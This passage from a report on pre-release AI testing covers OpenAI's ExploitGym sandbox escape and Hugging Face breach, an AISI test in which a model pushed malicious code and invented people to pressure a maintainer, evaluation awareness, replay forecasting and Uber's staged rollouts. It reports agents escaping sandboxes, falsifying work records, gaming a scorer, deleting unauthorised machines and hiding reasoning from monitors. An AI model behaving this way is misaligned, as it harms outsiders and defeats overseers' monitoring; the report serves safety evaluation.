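| Time and spending limits | How long a fault can continue | Long tasks |
| Reset after each run | What one run can leave for the next | Effects that build up over days |

Containers on the same host share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which takes more computing power but usually makes the machine harder to escape.

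Network access is the most awkward choice. Suppose the appliance shop turns its support chatbot into an agent that arranges returns. In a sealed sandbox, the agent can't reach the courier's booking service, so the team can't see how it handles an address the courier rejects. Connecting the real service would let the team test this, but a mistaken booking would send a van to somebody's house. An agent that gains control of the courier's service may also be able to reach everything that service can reach.

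A sandbox can also reveal information about its owner. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August alongside a longer technical report, describes a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to judge how well a model can hack and what protection it needs before release. In July, OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release.

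Each agent had its own container without direct internet access. Some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let agents install it from an internal service that stores software packages. The service could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet.

The service also undid two other measures in the table. Agents in separate containers could leave each other notes in it, and the notes remained after the runs ended.

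OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests because otherwise the test would have measured the filters. The test also ran without the system prompt OpenAI uses to tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds, and without the second model that can review risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual prompt and harness could cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its former level. If that prompt barely changes scores on the hacking tasks, testers have little reason to leave it out.

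The lack of monitoring is harder to justify, because watching an agent doesn't change what the test measures. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in this test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring may have benefited from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its search methods while studying the incident. The estimate also depends on agents writing openly about their plans, as the agents in this test did. Google's accidental penalty on a model's reasoning shows how training can make such plans harder to find.

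### Why the agents went outside

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The researchers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that the agents doing this analysis were often unreliable.

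Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

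The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so an agent could have passed without showing any of the skill that OpenAI wanted to measure. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

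Some agents tried to falsify the records of their work because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. A tester should keep at least one record that the agent cannot write to, such as network traffic logged on another machine.

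### The warnings in May, June and early July

The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May agents were getting onto the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

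On 27 June a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through the service. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The test continued until 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded the service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

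OpenAI had handled this as a security fault in one service. Some of its staff had seen the messages, but the people leading the response in July did not understand their significance. If they had, they might have asked why agents in separate containers were working together.

Repairing the service also did not change the model. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents for getting answers in unapproved ways, including by exchanging notes, and it thinks this probably made them more likely to do the same in the test. Like the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, the habit could persist after its cause was removed. After a leak in a training sandbox, a team therefore has to close the leak and check what the model learned from it.

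METR did not examine the events in training or OpenAI's response to them, so this part of the story rests on OpenAI's own account.

### Hugging Face noticed first

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on dozens of servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model was behind it.

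OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. OpenAI got its first useful alert on 19 July, because by then the agents had started attacking its own research computers. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. When they called Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion the following day.

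OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Luck may also have limited the damage. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but it doesn't know why so many stopped at once.

A tester could make this link much faster by keeping a searchable list of every outside address its agents contact, including those reached through shared services. With such a list, anyone at OpenAI who read Hugging Face's announcement could have searched for the company's name.

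### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed the package service from its sandboxes and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The longer-term changes address several separate failures:

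- Untrusted code from a model has to run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of computers.
- OpenAI monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- After a severe alert, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
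- Clearer rules set out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- Training gives more reward to agents that report a broken task or stop safely.

The 30-minute rule would have mattered most on 27 June, when staff let the test continue after a real alert. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to do so. But if a test runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in every 1,000, responders will have 20 false alarms to investigate. Half an hour is also a long time for agents that work at machine speed. OpenAI is working towards shutting down severe cases automatically.

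### A British test with the internet switched on

AISI's own incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that no agent escaped from a sandbox, because the institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

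Some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it did not reconsider that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

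General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, after up to three days of misconduct, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened its network controls, added monitoring during runs and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of the paused tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

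In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether Mythos 5's behaviour could be excused by a belief that everything was part of the exercise. They recreated the scenario with simulated targets. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The report, published in October, therefore advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault in the model, even if the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. In an accompanying post, AISI (2026) adds that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

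A tester can also be wrong about whether a sandbox is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. Testers could have checked for a connection simply by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before each test.

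### A test as a deployment

In each of these tests, a model acted on real systems before anybody had approved it for use. Testing a capable agent also deploys it, so the risks begin with the first run. OpenAI later required models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, but this doesn't remove the risks, because somebody has to run those tests on a model that hasn't yet passed them.

Testers can therefore start as they would with a canary, with a few closely watched agents on short time limits. OpenAI instead launched tens of thousands of agents on 8 July, a day after it resumed testing. About one in five AISI runs with Mythos 5 went wrong. If the runs had been independent, a trial of ten would have had about a 90% chance of at least one bad run. The true chance may have been lower because the runs were not fully independent: some agents found and used what an earlier one had left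 online. A small trial would also miss anything that happens only when hundreds of agents work together.

Sealing the sandbox completely is also risky, because the results may be a poor guide to real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves a model has the ability, but that it is unclear how far the result carries over to other settings. A failure in a sealed sandbox is even weaker evidence, since the model may have failed only because it couldn't download a program that any real attacker would have. A developer who trusts the low score may release the model with too little protection and cause harm outside the sandbox. A sealed sandbox also contains no strangers, so AISI might not have discovered in one that Mythos 5 would try to deceive them.

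The agents got out through OpenAI's package service, which was a limited connection. Such a connection is a reasonable compromise, but for many tests it is safer to copy the likely tools into the sandbox beforehand and then disconnect it. The agent then has no service to attack, though it also can't fetch a tool that nobody predicted it would need.

Simulated websites and people can replace some of the outside contact that a sandbox removes, although a model may recognise them as part of a test. AISI now uses such simulations to compare model versions. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had, in simulations that involved no real maintainer.

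## Replaying past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave

Real conversations give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than simulated websites and people do, and the owner of a popular chatbot has millions of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a large test that replays such conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use.

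Conventional safety tests are poor at forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in use. Testers write or select difficult prompts, so if a model answers 5% of them badly, they still can't tell how many of a million ordinary conversations will go wrong.

### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the method into five steps:

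1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a grader (another model with fixed instructions) label every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
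5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The graders have to stay the same because a stricter one would find more misbehaviour even if the model hadn't changed.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

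The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime or encouragement to depend on the chatbot. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a search.

### Calculator hacking

One of the 20, calculator hacking, was new with GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. If a user asks for 17% of 2,340, the model correctly answers 397.8, but the user may think it looked something up. A test that checks only the answer would miss this.

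Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The original conversations didn't need to contain the habit, because ordinary requests were enough to trigger it in the new model. This is an advantage over tests that somebody has to write in advance. However, the researchers call the result limited evidence, because they already knew about the habit when they ran the search and it was unusually common.

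A search of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kind of misbehaviour. With about 700,000 conversations, this result is informative only about behaviours that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if the search detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times.

The search covered only misaligned behaviour. ChatGPT's goblins also became more common with GPT-5.1, but a harmless turn of phrase would not have counted.

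### Forecasting which problems will grow

OpenAI compared the replay with its Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that drew bad answers from earlier models. The tests cover nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, while the Challenging Prompts tests did so in seven.

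Part of this gap comes from the difficult prompts about extremism. No model gave a bad answer to any of them, so these prompts couldn't predict a rise or a fall, and the study counted all three ties as wrong. Excluding extremism, the replay scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts score seven out of ten.

In the other 14 comparisons, where the real change was smaller, the replay gave the right prediction eight times and the difficult prompts nine times. Neither is much better than chance, although a wrong prediction about a small change usually does little harm.

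Before a release, a team knows how large the forecast changes are but not how large the real ones will be. By the study's published figures, the replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12. A team therefore has good reason to investigate when the replay predicts a large rise in harmful content.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the score of 12 out of 13 as 92%, just after saying that the team examined 20 categories. Across all 20 categories, the replay forecast 84% of the large changes correctly.

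### Forecasting how common they will be

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The median error across all the study's forecasts was a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test. OpenAI registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so they couldn't fit the forecasts to them, although the model was already in use when they produced the final set.

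They compared the forecasts with a very simple alternative, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not overall. These six show how mixed the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
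| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. A team relying on it would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it had tripled.

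For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and K of N real replies show it, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Common behaviours influence the score most because their K is larger. The simulation did worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and these two results outweighed all its gains elsewhere. If neither method were better, chance would give the simulation a result at least this good about 66% of the time. The study therefore found no overall gain over assuming that nothing changes.

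The team had also registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simple alternative look worse than it was. The team found and corrected the mistake after seeing the results. Even with the wrong number, the simulation's advantage was not statistically significant.

Williams and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes an assumption of no change hard to beat. But assuming no change can't warn a team of a new problem. For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than this assumption for eight. The other three included calculator hacking, one of the changes that a team would most want to know about.

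### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the live service, or because people say different things to the new model. To separate these two causes, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations after its release.

Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-5.4 shows some behaviour in 20 of every 100,000 real replies. When it replays its own conversations, the rate is 10. The model and inputs are the same, so the simulated environment must account for this factor of two. When it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate is 8. Only the inputs have changed, so they account for a further factor of 1.25. The forecast of 8 is therefore too low by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The two errors can also partly cancel: if the older conversations had given a rate of 16, the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only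 1.25, making the simulation look more accurate than it was.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors in the real results. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and says it has since corrected this. Claude's decline in 2025 also showed that the same weights can behave differently on different serving software.

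Changes in the inputs mattered less, but they will be harder to control. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within a release than between releases. Some of this variation may come from edits to the system prompt. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

By July 2026 OpenAI was using the method for a product release. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a replay by GPT-5.6 Sol with one by GPT-5.5, so that biases common to both largely cancel out. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and found no calculator hacking. To check the simulation, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

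OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it could not check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation so much. It promised to make such checks possible in future. A team that continually improves its simulation needs to keep the old version running until it has compared that version's forecasts with the results.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness can mislead testers, since a model may behave well because it thinks somebody is grading it, or recklessly because it thinks nothing around it is real. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced alignment test results. It can also grow during training. A talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a model in which it rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late points in one reinforcement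 learning run.

OpenAI used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 could tell that it was being tested. The company showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. It also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, which researchers call metagaming.

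| Inputs | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | Nearly 100% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When the model mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the chatbot or asking for help with homework.

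GPT-5.2 evidently could not distinguish replayed chats from real ones. This makes the forecasts more believable, since the model had little basis for behaving better in the replays than in real use. But the comparison covers only one model in ordinary chat, where the past conversation is nearly all of the model's input.

### Coding agents and imitated tools

Replaying an agent's work requires more than the past conversation, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs and contact other services. By the time of the replay, those files and services have changed. Connecting the candidate model to the live versions could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

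OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. When the candidate asks to run a command, the imitating model writes what the tool would have returned. It has several sources to draw on:

- The record of the original run lets it return the same result for the same request, including errors such as a failed connection.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time lets it run many commands for real inside a container.
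- A database of other tool calls shows what their results usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services lets it look up what they would probably have returned.

To test how realistic the simulation is, OpenAI shows a judge model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one and asks which is real. If the judge can't tell, it will pick the simulation about 50% of the time. In the study, which used roughly 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the judge picked the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% with all of them. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this judge, though they also strengthened the judge.

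OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reported results from an early version. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but nearly all of this was minor. Serious misbehaviour, meaning an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, occurred in 0.01% of replays for each model.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replay showed a rise in serious misbehaviour, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored staff using the model. In one real case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. The agreement between simulation and real use is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the replay was only partly a forecast from an older model's traffic.

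In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of 54,218 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. A judge picked the simulation as real only 42.6% of the time.

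The original runs came from several models, so the 0.76% is not an exact comparison. OpenAI also recounted the flags without the tasks in which either model had shown signs of awareness, and GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra behaves better, though the recount could exclude only tasks in which a model had put its awareness into words.

### A version for outsiders

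Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, WildChat's creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published.

Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. The old chats were enough to reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly its real rate. Forecasts from them for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance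 but would be weak evidence for choosing between two models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger set of models, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, probably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

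WildChat works much less well for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. A public collection of recent agent tasks would help, but such tasks often contain company code that nobody wants to publish.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a comparison made with Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. But GPT-5.4 judged the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that it may favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order when they repeated the grading with o3, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

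### What a replay is likely to miss

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A single user would rarely see a fault at that rate, but if 500 million people each sent ChatGPT ten messages in a week, it would occur 25,000 times.

A larger replay can find rarer faults, but the number of conversations needed rises quickly. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Testers can replay more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correct the estimated fault rate for the uneven sampling. They still need difficult prompts and people who deliberately try to make the model fail.

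Each replay covers a single reply, and the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. A flattering model might lead somebody towards a bad decision over 20 messages, but the replay would show only one of them. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Slow effects may still matter for some behaviours, such as encouraging emotional dependence. GPT-5.4 did this three times as often as the simulation had forecast, though Williams and colleagues don't trace the cause of the error. Replaying separate conversations would also have been unlikely to predict the July 2026 breach, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

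People also change what they ask when a system can do new things. If a chatbot gains the ability to book flights, its old conversations will contain few flight-booking requests. The models in the study were similar enough for past conversations to remain fairly representative, so the results don't show how well the method would work after a major new feature is added. A shadow test on live inputs would use current requests, but people would still be writing them for the old version.

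Finally, the graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the model's written reasoning. For example, a grader identifies a fabricated fact by looking for reasoning in which the model indicates that the statement is untrue. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI also used that reasoning to identify misbehaviour in the coding replay, so some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 may have occurred because the monitor could no longer detect the misbehaviour.

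## Shadow tests and gradual rollout at Uber

OpenAI's replay uses past conversations. Uber, the ride-hailing company, also tests new models on live requests, first in shadow tests and then on a small share of its traffic. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*, a post of 30 October 2025, describes an internal platform that runs more than 400 machine-learning applications and makes more than 15 million predictions a second at peak times. Teams retrain many of these models every day or week, so the platform has to automate much of the testing.

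### How the shadow test works

Before a new model receives any requests, the platform checks that its files are complete and has it make a prediction from sample data. Several models share one container, so a crash in one can interrupt the others. Teams also run the new model on historical data, as in a replay test.

Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) describes the next step, in which the platform copies live requests to the candidate and logs its predictions beside the current model's. A test usually lasts days or weeks and can cover all the traffic or a selected part. Because a busy model makes millions of predictions, the platform can log only a sample, in which case it sends the candidate only the requests it will log.

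Logging pairs of predictions matters because averages can hide large differences. Suppose the current model predicts a wait of 5 minutes for one rider and 15 for another, while the candidate predicts 15 and 5. Both sets of predictions have the same average and spread, but the models disagree by 10 minutes about each rider. With the pairs, a team can find the largest disagreements and check whether they share something, such as an airport pickup. Once the cars have arrived, the team can see which model was closer.

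Two ways of saving computing power make the test less realistic. The platform fetches shared inputs once for both models, so the candidate may look faster than it would be alone. It can also pause shadow models when the service is overloaded, so the test may miss the busiest hours, when a slow model would do the most harm.

Uber offers two kinds of shadow test. In one, a team writes its own rules for comparing the models. The other runs by default for the applications it supports, but in October 2025 it mainly detected shifts in the predictions. A shift isn't necessarily a fault, since a better model must also make different predictions.

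Uber reported in the same post that more than 75% of its critical online applications used shadow tests, and that it planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. Teams also get full credit under Uber's scoring system if they run their own live experiments instead, so the 75% figure may include some releases in which customers received the candidate's predictions.

Uber doesn't publish how many faults its shadow tests find. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Governed Capability Evolution* for simulated robots that received six rounds of new skills. Shadow tests revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests alone could not detect.

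### What a shadow test cannot show

A shadow test is safe because the candidate's outputs affect nobody, but for the same reason it can't measure the effects they would have. How much this matters depends on what the model predicts.

Predicted arrival times are easy to check in a shadow test, because the car arrives whichever prediction the rider saw. Fares are harder to check, because the rider sees only the current model's price. If the rider accepts $18, nobody knows whether they would have paid the candidate model's $21. Similarly, if the candidate would have sent a different driver, that trip never happened and can't be examined.

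A shadow test of a fraud model can reveal the payments the candidate would needlessly block, but not the frauds it would newly let through. When the current model allows a payment that the candidate would have blocked, the company eventually learns whether the payment was fraudulent. It never learns this when the current model blocks a payment that the candidate would have allowed.

Hospitals' silent trials have the same limit. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running first for high-risk uses. Where outputs influence what people do, it suggests a limited rollout with stopping rules the team sets beforehand.

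### From a small share to everyone

In a gradual rollout, Uber's platform divides requests between the current model and the candidate instead of copying them, so some customers get the candidate's predictions. Uber says the candidate's first share of requests is small but doesn't give a figure. If error rates, response times or processor use exceed their limits, the platform automatically returns to the last version that worked.

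These triggers mostly concern how well the software runs. "Error rates" probably means failed requests, because the right answer to a prediction often isn't known until later. A model that quickly returns wrong arrival times might not trigger a rollback. To catch such faults, a separate monitoring system checks for missing inputs, differences between live and training data, and changes in the predictions, such as a model becoming less certain. It can alert staff and, in high-risk cases, stop a model from being promoted.

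A more explicit schedule comes from three Uber researchers. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, give this example for a change to an app:

| Day | New version | Comparison group on the old version | Other users on the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
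| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The method covers changes to code and settings in general, and Uber doesn't say in its 2025 post whether it uses the method for model releases. Each day the system compares the first two groups on measures such as the share of sessions with a successful login, an order or a crash. If it finds a significant difference, it alerts the developers, and they or the system can reverse the change.

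Comparing the new version with all 99% of users who have the old one, instead of only 1%, can produce a false result. Suppose an app with 100,000 sessions a day fails in 1% of sessions on Friday and 3% on Saturday, whichever version people use. The new version gets 1% of sessions on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Over both days it fails in 1,510 of 51,000 sessions, or 3.0%, while the old version fails in 2,490 of 149,000, or 1.7%. The new version looks much worse only because most of its sessions were on Saturday. With a comparison group of the same size as the new version's group each day, both rates would be 3.0%.

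Zhao and colleagues also tried two rules that set the size of each day's group based on the results so far, rather than on a fixed schedule. An evidence-based rule makes the group large enough to detect the smallest difference the team cares about. A risk-based rule makes the group as large as possible while keeping the chance of too large a loss, such as more than a set number of orders, below a limit (here 10%).

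They tested the rules on a week of real data, with 200 trials of each. In half of the comparisons the new version was harmless, and in the other half they had artificially made one measure about 5% worse:

| Rule | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to release a harmless change fully | Faulty trials that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with 5% on day 2 | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed, with 10% on day 2 | 52 | 63 | 22% |
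| Evidence-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based rule was fastest at both tasks and exceeded the loss limit no more often than the slow schedule. Zhao and colleagues still recommend starting with a fixed schedule, which is easier to set up and understand. Even the fastest rule needed nearly two days to detect the fault, although the fault affected something that happens in about 70% of sessions.

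### How many cases a test needs

Rare failures take far longer to find. If a failure affects a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a team needs this to be 0.05 or less, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure that affects 1 in 10,000 cases, n is about 30,000.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. The appliance shop, with 4,000 conversations a day, would test the prompt on at most 800 conversations in that time. With 800 conversations, it could be 95% sure of encountering a fault only if the fault affected at least one conversation in about 270. To be equally sure of encountering a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, it would have to keep the new prompt at 10% of traffic for 75 days, and somebody would still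 have to recognise the fault when it appeared.

Seeing one failure doesn't show that the new version is worse, because the old one may fail just as often. To compare their failure rates, p₁ and p₂, the team needs this many cases in each group:

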